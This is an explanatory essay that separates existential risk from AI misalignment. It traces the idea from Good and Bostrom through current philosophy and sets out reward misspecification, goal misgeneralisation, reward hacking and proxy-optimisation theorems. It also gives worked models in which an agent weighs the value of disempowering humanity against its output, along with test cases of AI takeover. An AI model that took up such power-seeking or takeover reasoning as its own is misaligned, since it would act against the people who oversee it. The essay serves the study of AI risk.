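# Existential Risk from Advanced AI and How It Differs from Misalignment

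## Two concerns that are often treated as one

Existential risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI will cause human extinction or some other event that permanently and drastically destroys humanity's potential. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its designers or users did not intend, even if the difference is slight. Writers often treat the two as one subject because the best-known story of AI catastrophe involves a very powerful system with the wrong goals. But many misaligned systems threaten nobody's survival, and an AI system that does exactly what its owner asks could still help cause an existential catastrophe if the owner asks for something terrible.

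### Training, goals and agents

Programmers write most software line by line, so someone who wants to know why it does a certain thing can look up the instruction. Developers of modern AI systems instead set up a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable settings, and an automatic procedure changes the settings little by little until the outputs score better on some measure. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes two stages of this process for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In pre-training, developers train the network to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. In fine-tuning, they train it further for a particular job. For a chatbot, this usually includes asking people which of two answers they prefer and adjusting the network towards the kind of answer they choose.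 Developers also train models by rewarding work that a computer can check, such as a program that passes its tests.

Developers choose the training examples and the measure of success, but they do not write goals into the finished system. If the system has any goals, they are whatever the training happened to produce.

A system has a goal if it steers towards some outcome in a range of circumstances and tries another way when the first one fails. It doesn't need feelings or consciousness to do this. In older programs, an engineer could sometimes find the goal by reading the code. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Inspecting the machine could not show that it would win the match, but might show that it searched for winning positions and not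 for losing ones. A trained network has no such code, so researchers mostly have to infer its goals from what it does. Humans invented contraception even though evolution selected them for leaving descendants, and a network's goals may likewise differ from the measure used to train it.

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, with little step-by-step human direction. Turning a chatbot into an agent can require surprisingly little extra software. A chatbot produces text for a person to read, but the same model can act if ordinary software runs that text as commands on a computer and feeds the results back. The discussion under Paul Christiano's post *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* (2022) includes a forecast of a use that is now common: a programmer complains that a function is too slow, and the system sets up a test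 version of the code, finds the fault and asks what the function ought to do.

### What the main terms mean

An AI system is aligned when its goals match what its designers or users intend, and "alignment" is also the name of the research that aims at this. In 2018, Christiano, an early developer of the technique of training AI on human preferences, proposed a deliberately narrow definition: an AI is aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants. If an assistant buys apples because it believes its employer likes them, but the employer prefers oranges, Christiano still counts the assistant as aligned because it is trying to do what the employer wants. Better information would make it a better assistant, but not a more aligned one.

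Other definitions depend on a system's behavior, not its motive. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) states the problem as how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions", and Burden and colleagues call a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular person or institution, or of humanity as a whole. By those standards, the apples are a failure of sorts. The difference is easy to overlook, but it can change whether a real system counts as misaligned. A chatbot that gives a false answer may be trying to tell the truth but lack the knowledge, or it may be trying to please the user. Christiano's definition counts only the second case as misalignment, and the two can look exactly alike from the outside.

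Alignment in this sense leaves open whose intentions count and whether they are decent. An AI that faithfully serves a murderer is aligned with the murderer. That sounds perverse, so some people want to build good values into the meaning of "aligned." But "misaligned" would then cover both a machine that has gone wrong and one that works perfectly for a wicked owner, and these need very different remedies.

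Disempowerment is the loss of humanity's ability to shape its own future, and an AI takeover is disempowerment that AI systems bring about by actively seizing power. Misuse is harm done by people who deliberately use an AI system that does what they ask. Misalignment comes in degrees and disempowerment in more than one kind, but these rough definitions are enough to pull the two concerns apart:

| | No threat to humanity's future | A threat to humanity's future |
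|---|---|---|
| **Misaligned** | A chatbot that flatters its users, though its makers wanted candour | A system with unintended goals that seizes power from people |
| **Not misaligned** | A translation program that translates | A dictator who rules, permanently, through AI that obeys every order |

The flattering chatbot is a natural product of the training just described. People who rate answers tend to like being agreed with, so a network that learns from their ratings may learn to agree. Its makers did not want that. The flattery can do real harm, for instance by encouraging someone to make a ruinous investment, but it does not threaten humanity's survival.

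AI that works as intended could still help a dictator set up a regime that never ends, and humanity would then have lost its future. Rulers have always needed large numbers of people to do their work, and soldiers and officials can refuse. But according to one reply in the discussion under Christiano's 2022 post, it may become possible to run an oppressive state with hardly any humans if AI drives down the value of human labour.

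The table is slightly misleading because it makes the columns look as clearly defined as the rows. A goal belongs to a system, but danger also depends on what the system can do, what people have connected it to, and how well everyone else can defend themselves. The same unintended goal could be a nuisance in a weak system and a disaster in a strong one.

### How the two concerns became entangled

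The people who first wrote about unintended goals in machines were mainly worried about human extinction, rather than problems like flattering chatbots. The British mathematician Irving John Good was among the earliest to connect unintended goals to extinction explicitly. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) predicted that a sufficiently capable machine would design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that the result might be utopia or extermination. He thought the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

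In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The paper opens by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. It also suggests valuing the machine at a million times the worth of the economist John Maynard Keynes, but adds that "the sign is uncertain", meaning the value could be negative.

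By 1970 Good had also seen why an off switch might not help, in a passage reproduced in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas. He argued that the machine could recommend its own operators, choosing older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. He concluded that people had to watch the machine's "motivation", as they would a politician's.

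Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded an institute to work on the problem, called the desired motivation "Friendly AI". *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) uses the term for the production of actions that benefit people and do not harm them, in any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans, even one far beyond human ability. It describes the stake as "the future of humanity". It also discusses a scenario in which a sceptic imagines an AI that is told to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, and converts the whole solar system into computing hardware to do it.

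The best-known version comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom supposes that well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in the goal system of a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual abilities. Its top goal is to make paperclips, so it starts turning first the Earth and then portions of space into paperclip factories. The AI has no ill will toward people. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe the same problem as indifference, because people need scarce resources to live and a powerful AI might have other uses for those resources.

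These texts make strong assumptions about what an AI could do. Bostrom's superintelligence quite possibly has no rivals, and it can bring about almost any outcome and thwart anyone who tries to stop it. If such a system has the wrong goal, catastrophe follows almost by definition, so writers who made these assumptions had little need for separate terms for misalignment and existential catastrophe. Some also classified failures differently from later writers. Bostrom lists the paperclip machine and a superintelligence built to serve only its creators as two examples of failing to make the machine philanthropic, whereas the table above puts them in different rows.

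The vocabulary began to spread once there were learning systems to study. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* asks how to make agents act as their users intend. This question can be studied with an agent in a simulated environment, where a typical failure is exploiting a bug in the simulator. The question doesn't mention catastrophe, which is an advantage for running experiments.

Meanwhile, some people who were worried about catastrophe used milder words for it. In an interview quoted in *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020), the researcher Andrew Critch recalls that around 2015 and 2016, when it was hard to talk about bad outcomes at all, people who cared about extinction used "AI safety" as a euphemism. Critch had since heard people seriously say that navigation for self-driving cars is not really AI safety. Critch and David Krueger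 proposed "existential safety" for the larger worry. The post's author admits that, before hearing the interview, they had assumed solving alignment would prevent an AI-related existential catastrophe and had never examined the link.

From about 2020, as companies fine-tuned language models for the public, people also began to use "alignment" to mean making a chatbot helpful, honest and polite. Christiano's 2022 post, written soon after the release of ChatGPT, objects to letting this meaning replace the earlier one. Christiano agreed that chatbots can be misaligned. ChatGPT made up facts and often doubled down when challenged, and models said offensive things or helped users break the law when their makers would have preferred that they didn't. Christiano thought these systems were useful for testing alignment methods, though they could not yet take over the world. But the main reason to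 care about those methods was the risk of an irreversible catastrophe, which Christiano put at around 10–20%.

Christiano worried that if companies presented extremely cautious and inoffensive chatbots as the great success of alignment, people who found the chatbots irritating might turn against alignment as a whole. He therefore separated the technique of alignment from policy about how AI systems should behave. Solving alignment would let each developer decide whether its systems write sexual material or comment on politics. The only decision he wanted to press on all developers was not to deploy a system with a significant risk of killing everyone.

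The comments under the post suggest the worry was reasonable. One reader complained that alignment had quietly turned into "forcing AI to express the correct politics" and asked whether anybody still cared about extinction. Another described people's anger when Stability AI held back a new version of its image generator to retrain it without sexual content, and knew of someone who had bought expensive hardware just to train an alternative. These are anecdotes from an audience with strong views, but they show that some people who followed the subject closely were mixing up the two meanings.

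In his reply, *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term applications*, Stephen Casper accepted the point about backlash but objected to the idea that work on existential safety is separate from work on present systems. The two positions are compatible, because a method for making a chatbot honest may well help with a far more dangerous system, even though a dishonest chatbot does not itself threaten humanity's survival.

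A later exchange under Christiano's post shows how the two concerns differ in practice. A reader asked how to judge whether GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, carried a significant risk of killing everyone. The answer was to test first whether the model could do so if it tried, and then to consider why its training might lead it to try. GPT-4 was not capable enough, so the verdict did not depend on its goals. For a more capable system, the verdict would depend on its goals and on much else, because unintended goals alone do not imply that humanity may lose its future.

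## How severe misalignment must be to threaten humanity

The usual definitions of misalignment don't distinguish an AI system whose goals differ slightly from what its makers wanted from one that would wipe out humanity to achieve its goals. The first kind is probably not rare, but the argument that misalignment could lead to existential catastrophe depends on the second.

### Definitions that cover trivial cases

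Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, compares three definitions of misalignment from the philosophical literature on AI risk. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales call a goal misaligned if it is "undesirable from a human perspective". Joe Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as behaviour that nobody intended and that arises from problems with the system's objectives. Leonard Dung calls a system misaligned if its goals do not correspond to the goals its designers want it to have.

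These definitions classify some cases differently. An AI that faithfully serves a murderer is misaligned under Ngo and Bales's definition, but aligned under Dung's if the murderer designed it. A system with a terrible goal that it has not yet acted on is misaligned under Dung's definition, though it has shown no misaligned behaviour in Carlsmith's sense.

All three definitions, however, cover trivial cases. Thorstad imagines an agent that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. This goal is slightly undesirable and its designers did not want the agent to have it, so the agent is misaligned under Ngo and Bales's definition and under Dung's. If it then acts on the goal in a way its designers did not intend, such as by talking someone out of drinking coffee, it also meets Carlsmith's definition.

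A definition this broad is not a serious problem when people use it to sort failures in a laboratory. It becomes one when an argument uses "misaligned" in two premises, first that companies will soon deploy misaligned agents, and second that misaligned agents would disempower humanity. If "misaligned" includes the green-tea agent, the first premise is easy to believe and the second is absurd. An earlier paper, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022), avoids this by making severity part of the definition, writing of goals that are "very undesirable (in other words, misaligned)". But the first premise then needs a much better defence, because its proponents have to show that training will produce very undesirable goals and not just imperfect ones.

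### Where unintended goals come from

Reward misspecification means rewarding a system in training for something that only approximates what people want. Thorstad recounts an experiment in which researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of one part of the red brick, which stacking would raise. The robot learned to turn the red brick over instead.

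Even when the reward is right, an AI can learn a goal that fits its training situations but differs from the intended goal in new ones. This is called goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to open chests, which required keys. An agent that valued keys for their own sake would also have done well in training, because collecting keys was part of the task. When the researchers moved their agent to surroundings with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests.

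Both agents failed badly at their tasks, but neither put anyone in danger. The two mechanisms explain why a goal can be wrong, but not how wrong it will be. Careful training may not keep the error small, and a small error may still do a lot of harm.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction, with four possible settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains collide, at 0. The agent values the first three exactly as people do but values the collision at 1, so it will choose the collision. The number of settings grows exponentially as switches are added, so one disastrous mistake becomes a smaller share of the total, and a test that measures how often the agent agrees with people becomes less likely to find it.

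A small error can also ruin the result. People often choose things as a means to something else, and an AI that learns from their choices may mistake the means for the end. If Alice eats vegetables for her health, her AI assistant may conclude that she enjoys them. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a toy environment to examine how much damage this confusion can do. An agent waits in a resting state, which is worth nothing, until it gets the chance to do a chore. It loses 1 point by doing the chore, then receives a large prize and returns to resting.

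Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the chance of moving on from rest is one in a hundred at each step. A full round then takes 102 steps on average and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 a step. Suppose also that the reward wrongly includes 5 points for the chore, because people always seemed to choose it. Under this reward, going round earns about 1.03 a step, but repeating the chore forever earns 5 a step. The agent therefore never leaves the chore, and its true score is −1 a step, the lowest possible in this world.

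Marklund and colleagues made the world sensitive in this way by making the prize hard to get back to and the chore easy to repeat. In other surroundings, the same mistake might do almost no harm. The size of a training error is therefore a poor guide to the size of the harm, and relying on it can lead to underestimates as well as overestimates. Assessing the threat to humanity's survival requires looking at what the finished system would give up.

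### Underweighting and swamping

Thorstad describes two forms of misalignment that would be severe enough to threaten humanity. In catastrophic underweighting, an agent considers some kind of human disempowerment significantly less bad than it should. In rapid swamping, an agent cares so much about some other goal that a feasible amount of success would, in the agent's view, outweigh the harm of disempowering humanity.

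Suppose an agent values its output, whatever that is, and subtracts a penalty D if humanity is disempowered. Ordinary conduct yields an output of 100. The agent will take over if the output from takeover minus D exceeds 100.

| Penalty D | Output from takeover | Value of takeover to the agent | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 million | −999 million | Declines |
| 10,000 | 1 million | 990,000 | Accepts (underweighting) |
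| 1 billion | 1 trillion | 999 billion | Accepts (swamping) |

The agent in the second row does count disempowerment as bad, with a penalty of 10,000. That is a hundred times everything it gets from ordinary conduct, and the agent might look scrupulous in daily life. But the penalty would have to be at least 999,900 to make the agent decline.

The agent in the third row has the same values as the one in the first and differs only in how much it can produce. A developer who tested it when it could produce at most a million would have correctly found that it declined to take over. That result would not have shown what the agent would do once it could produce a trillion. Underweighting depends only on a system's values, whereas swamping depends on both its values and its powers, so a system can become severely misaligned through swamping without any change in its goals.

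Swamping happens only if the agent keeps valuing more output however much it already has. If it stopped caring beyond a hundred million, a penalty of one billion would always be large enough to deter it. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) distinguish open-ended goals, such as maximising pleasure, from closed-ended ones, such as having fun tonight. They think developers will have strong incentives to build systems with open-ended goals. If they are right, swamping is the more worrying of the two forms, because getting the penalty roughly right would not prevent it.

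Even the green-tea agent is harmless only if the value it places on tea levels off as the number of cups grows. Suppose it overvalues each cup by a thousandth of a unit. Over a few thousand cups, the error adds up to a few units, which is negligible. But if the agent could bring about ten trillion cups, the error would add up to ten billion units, more than the penalty in the first row.

The example assumes that the agent puts everything on one scale and picks the largest total, but real systems may not work like that. An agent with a flat prohibition on disempowering people would refuse to do so in all three rows. Thorstad makes a similar point about humans. Money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people have many goals that limit one another,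 and an AI system might too.

### Harm from an incomplete goal

An agent that doesn't seek power can still do great damage if its goal leaves out things that people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about this. In its model, a human cares about several features of the world and wants more of each, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. The human can change the world only through a robot, and gives the robot a proxy, a stand-in goal that includes only some of the features.

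If the robot settles on a final state, every feature that the proxy omits will be at its lowest possible level. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise a feature that the proxy includes. That would improve its score, so the robot would not yet have settled.

That need not be a disaster, because the lowest possible level may be tolerable. The main theorem gives the condition under which outcomes get arbitrarily bad. Let U(s) be the true value of a state s, and let C(s) ≤ 0 mean that resources allow s. The condition is that, for every level u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. If the condition holds, then for any such proxy and any level u, optimising the proxy eventually lowers true value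 to u or below, provided that an omitted feature can fall far enough.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* illustrates the last proviso with a small example. True value is the sum of two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y), and limited resources mean that 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20. The best feasible state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. A robot that maximizes only happiness will push beauty to its lowest possible value. If that minimum is zero, happiness rises to about 4.25, for the same total. If it is −1,000, happiness rises to about 4.32 and the total falls to roughly −996. The robot gives up the extra thousand units of beauty for 0.07 more happiness because its goal gives beauty no weight.

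In the model, nobody fights the robot, and the robot does not try to gain control over anyone. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore cite the theorem as an argument for catastrophe that does not rely on instrumental convergence, the thesis that power, resources and similar means are useful for almost any goal. But the model lets the robot bring about any state that resources allow, while the human can act only through the robot. The robot does not need to seek power because it already has it. Anyone who applies the theorem to a real system still has to explain how that system came to control so much.

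The other assumptions hold to varying degrees. Neth points out that the floors may not be low. In the example above, if the floor is zero and the world starts with 2 of each feature, the single-minded robot raises the total from 4 to 4.25. This is a fair objection to the theorem as a general account of why proxies go wrong, but it is less reassuring about extinction, because the floor for the number of living people is zero, and reaching it would mean extinction.

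Neth also objects that the compactness condition excludes any scale of value with a worst possible level, although proxies can clearly do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. He proposes a different condition, "Actual Balance", which requires that at least one feature the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. If this condition holds, optimising the proxy eventually makes the world worse than it was at the start. Human survival seems to fit the condition well. People are alive now, and most of us would regard any world without them as worse than this one, however good it was in other respects. But it does not follow that a real system's goal would omit survival.

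Including every feature would not make the goal safe either. Cross and colleagues study an agent that cares about everything people care about but trades the features off at different rates than people do. A restaurant's AI might value both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, yet sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. Such an agent is at least guaranteed to end in an efficient state, where no feature can improve unless another gets worse. The outcome can therefore be terrible only if at least one efficient state is terrible by human standards.

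The theorem also assumes that the proxy never changes and that the robot optimises it completely, but people can usually revise a goal or switch a system off. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a system recommends content online using a proxy that counts advertising revenue and engagement quality but omits diversity and community well-being. True value rises at first and then falls, so a company that noticed the fall in time could change the proxy. They show that regular updates can guarantee improvement if the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't interfere with the updates, and if people choose the right features to put in the proxy at each step. Neth doubts that people could measure all the features well enough to make those choices, but he thinks simply stopping when things get worse is a plausible remedy, if the system allows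 it. His results and theirs concern the long run and do not show how soon the harm begins.

### How likely a very bad goal is

Showing that a goal could be catastrophic does not show that training would produce it. Cross and colleagues prove that, in a world whose states vary continuously, any test that allows even a tiny amount of disagreement with human values will let some catastrophic goals through. They construct such a goal by taking the true values and adding a very thin spike at the worst state, so that the goal ranks that state as best. They concede that such a goal is not particularly natural and that their result does not establish how likely it is. Estimating that likelihood would require knowing which goals training tends to produce, and they have no account of this.

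Goodhart's law is the maxim that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) examines how the harm from optimising a measure depends on the gap between that measure and the true goal. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, in which very large ones are extremely rare, heavy optimisation does little harm. If large gaps are more common, it can do a great deal of harm, without limit in the worst cases. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), a follow-up, calls for empirical study of how common the harmful patterns are in real applications. Until somebody does that work, the mathematics supports a conditional warning but no particular level of alarm.

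Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that an agent with a fixed goal about outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe once it is capable enough. They acknowledge that most known cases of reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, have been harmless. One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If it does nothing, the grid carries on as before. If it acts at random, it probably does little harm, because even getting a code change accepted takes skill. The agent becomes dangerous when it is extremely competent at pursuing the wrong score. Limiting its capability by the right amount can avert the catastrophe and still leave a valuable system.

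Under these conditions, a designer could make the goal safe only by supplying a prohibitively large amount of information about human preferences. However, the text used to train language models contains an enormous amount of information about what people want, and sceptics of severe misalignment rely heavily on this point.

### Whether moral understanding prevents gross errors

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to run medical trials. Thorstad can easily see how mistakes this large could arise if engineers had to give machines goals as short, formal instructions. But he sees no reason to assume that a superintelligent system would need such crude instructions when today's language models do not. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron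 Domenico Kirk-Giannini stress that these models consistently show a high degree of moral understanding, which makes them much less prone to exploit a badly stated goal.

Thorstad tried Russell's story on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. He told it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider infecting all living humans with tumours. It refused because, it said, the aim was to save lives and end suffering. It also rejected collecting keys without opening chests. Thorstad expects goals to misgeneralise less as systems become more capable and train on a wider range of situations, and he notes that no known case is nearly severe enough to cause a catastrophe.

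Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that knowing what people want is different from wanting it. Even biologists use contraception, though they know what evolution selected people for. A system that knew which answers its makers approved of, but wanted something quite different from what they wanted, could give the same reply about the tumours as a system that was horrified by the idea.

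This seems right as far as it goes, and it limits what Thorstad's test can establish. In terms of the earlier example, GPT-4o's answers showed knowledge that people would set the penalty D very high. That is weak evidence about the penalty GPT-4o would apply as an agent, if it would apply one at all. Marklund and colleagues' model has the same gap between knowledge and goals. Their agent has perfect information about its surroundings, and the catastrophe happens because its goal lacks information about human preferences. More knowledge would not help unless training also incorporated that knowledge into the goal.

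But the reply does not restore Russell's original story. Developers once had reason to fear that they could never spell out everything they cared about. A system that understands the unstated parts of a request removes much of that difficulty, because developers can ask it to do what they mean. They still have to get it to care about what they mean, so severe misalignment remains possible. But the distinction between knowing and wanting does not show that they will fail, or that severe misalignment is likely.

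The lack of severe examples so far also gives the sceptics little support. An agent that cannot feasibly take over will behave much the same whether its penalty for disempowering people is 10,000 or one billion. The simple agents that hoarded keys or turned bricks had no opportunity to reveal severe misalignment, so their behaviour is weak evidence for either side. Better evidence would have to come from more capable systems that can act on their goals, in situations where pursuing those goals requires doing something they know people would forbid.

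## What counts as an existential catastrophe

A severely misaligned AI system would pursue its goals even if doing so permanently disempowered humanity. This makes it an existential threat only if permanent disempowerment counts as an existential catastrophe, and common definitions differ on whether it does.

### Scale and permanence

Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines an existential risk as one that could either wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" too early or permanently and drastically destroy its potential to develop in desirable ways. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, regards the two definitions as essentially equivalent, because extinction would also destroy humanity's potential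 and Ord uses "humanity" as shorthand for something like "Earth-originating intelligent life".

Humanity could lose its potential without dying out. Besides extinction, Ord lists an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation carries on in a terrible form it cannot escape. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a scenario in which a misaligned superintelligence takes over and conserves some humans, much as people conserve giant pandas, so that our species would survive but the future would have almost no value.

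The philosopher Derek Parfit explained why permanence matters so much by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Unlike most people, he thought the difference between the two wars was far bigger than the difference between peace and the first war, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will remain habitable for at least a billion more. Bostrom calculates that if the planet can support a billion people at a time for a billion years, and each lives for about a century, then 10^16 people could still be born, which is more than a million times the number alive today.

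By the same reasoning, a horror that ends may not be existential. Bostrom's earlier paper *Existential Risks* (2002) classes a decade-long Nazi-style Reich as an "endurable" risk because humanity could eventually recover, though he did not mean that it would be acceptable.

A permanent loss must also be drastic to count, so the definition sets a cutoff on what may be a continuous scale. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example in which this leads to a bad decision. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian habits would permanently make the future 5% less valuable. If a good future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Someone who cared only about avoiding existential catastrophe would still choose the government, because the 5% loss is not drastic enough to count.

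Permanence is also hard to establish. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and leaves only a slight chance of escape. This seems like an existential catastrophe, but if humanity did escape, the loss would not have been permanent. They therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. A later escape would be an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that greatly raises expected value.

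Greaves prefers a more exact definition of this kind. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E_C[V] > α (E[V] − E_X[V])

Here E[V] is the expected value of the future before the event, E_C[V] is what it would be if C happened, and E_X[V] is what it would be if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. The fraction α is large, perhaps 0.5 or 0.9, so an event qualifies if it reduces expected value by nearly as much as extinction would.

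Greaves also considers a dictatorship that has secretly made itself permanent. When people find out, their forecasts for the future get much worse, but the catastrophe happened earlier, when the dictators took over. Greaves therefore calculates E_C[V] from what an event would cause, ignoring what it would only reveal.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish outcomes from forecasts in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* In their view, a low estimated chance of recovery does not make a collapse irreversible, and anyone who calls a loss permanent has to show why nobody could restore what was lost.

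### What people could lose

The term "potential" leaves open which losses would destroy it. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) distinguishes four outcomes over the next few thousand years. In extinction, human life ends completely. In near-extinction, the population is drastically smaller for thousands of years. In loss of autonomy, AI systems become so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny. In loss of control, AI systems hold political power over humanity but may leave people much freedom in their personal lives.

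They count extinction, near-extinction and loss of autonomy as existential, but not loss of control. They say this choice of terminology makes no real difference to their arguments about how humanity might survive, although a stricter definition of doom makes doom less likely. By contrast, Sienicki and Sienicki treat humanity as having reached an existential endpoint if it permanently loses meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and any realistic means of regaining it, even if people remain numerous and prosperous. Because definitions differ in this way, two people could agree on every forecast about AI and still report very different probabilities of existential catastrophe.

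In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes two meanings of "power". Power-over is the extent to which one person can get another to do things the other would not otherwise do. Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things, and Bales is mainly interested in the capacity to build a flourishing life.

Someone can have power over people without disempowering them. A good basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, but the players consent and benefit. Bales uses "domination" for illegitimate power over someone. He stays mostly neutral about what makes power illegitimate, but suggests it matters whether the holder could use it against the interests of the people subject to it. On a view that goes back to the philosopher Philip Pettit, having such power is enough for domination, even if the holder never uses it.

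Bales calls the loss of power-to "incapacitation". People who are incapacitated can no longer obtain food and shelter, form relationships or make meaningful lives. "Disenfranchisement" is the loss of humanity's influence over the shape of civilisation, and it can happen without incapacitation. In one of his examples, people keep control of most of the Earth's resources and live well there, while AI systems settle the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation in which humans have no say.

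The argument that humans will lose power because AI systems will gain it is invalid, because it uses "power" in two of these senses. The usual reason to expect AI systems to gain power is that power helps with almost any goal. Power in this sense is power-to, which includes money, computers and energy, and one party can gain it without another losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich and able to do much more, and the patients may also become able to do more. One party's gain is always another's loss when "power" means domination, because nobody can dominate without somebody else being dominated.

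Bales thinks the argument can be repaired in two ways. One is to show that AI systems would seek power over people by force rather than trade, perhaps to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. The other is to show that the way AI systems acquire or use power-to would leave people with less of it. Easily accessible land and energy are limited, and a system that took nearly all of them could incapacitate people without giving them orders. Systems with modest goals would probably need only modest resources, so the second repair works best for very large or unlimited goals.

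### Four test cases

The definitions agree that a machine killing everyone and leaving nothing of value behind would be an existential catastrophe, but they disagree about less familiar cases. In one case, an AI governs well and leaves people free in their private lives, but nobody can ever remove it. In another, humans die out and flourishing artificial successors replace them. In a third, AI systems seize control and people win it back after fifty years. In a fourth, a human dictator rules forever through AI that obeys every order.

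| | Bostrom and Ord | Cotton-Barratt and Ord | Cappelen and colleagues | Sienicki and Sienicki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Good AI ruler nobody can remove** | Only if its rule wastes most of humanity's potential | Only if most expected value goes | No | Yes |
| **Flourishing successors** | No | Not if their future is about as valuable | Yes | Yes, unless they count as continuing humanity's future |
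| **Control regained after fifty years** | No | Yes, if recovery was very unlikely | No | No |
| **Human dictator with obedient AI** | Yes, if the regime is bad enough | Yes, if the regime is bad enough | Not clearly covered | Unclear |

Cappelen and colleagues would call the good ruler's rule a loss of control, not an existential catastrophe. Bales would call it disenfranchisement. It might also be domination, since the AI could turn against people's interests even if it never does. For Bostrom, the answer depends on what the AI does with the future. He counts a "flawed realization" as an existential catastrophe, in which humanity develops mature technology but achieves only a small part of the value it could have had, and can never correct this. A ruler that kept everyone comfortable but permanently prevented further improvement might fit that description.

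The definitions differ most in how they treat humanity's possible successors. Bostrom sees no reason to think that what we value follows the boundaries of a biological species. He thinks it might be very desirable for people to change themselves so much that they no longer counted as *Homo sapiens*, and that permanently ruling out such a change might itself be an existential catastrophe. Ord also means to leave room for successors, as *Are existential risks just about humanity* points out. Cappelen and colleagues define extinction as the complete elimination of human life, so even a happy replacement of humans by successors would count as existential. Sienicki and Sienicki classify biological extinction as existential because they assume it would also end humanity's prospects, and they say that anyone who thinks successors could preserve those prospects would have to revise the classification.

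Critch and Krueger raise an intermediate case in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), asking whether humanity would be extinct if no biological people remained but digital emulations of human minds survived. They leave the question open because they suspect the answer makes little difference to most current safety work.

Under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, whether the fifty-year loss of control was an existential catastrophe depends on how likely people were to regain control. Suppose the future is worth 100 if people are in charge and nothing if they never regain control. If they had a 2% chance of regaining it, the takeover reduced expected value from 100 to about 2, so it was an existential catastrophe even though they eventually succeeded. If they had a 90% chance, expected value fell only to about 90, so it was not. Under Bostrom's definition,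 it was not an existential catastrophe in either case, because the loss was not permanent. Bales's senses of disempowerment have no minimum duration, so people who lived their whole lives under AI rule would have been disempowered even if their grandchildren regained control.

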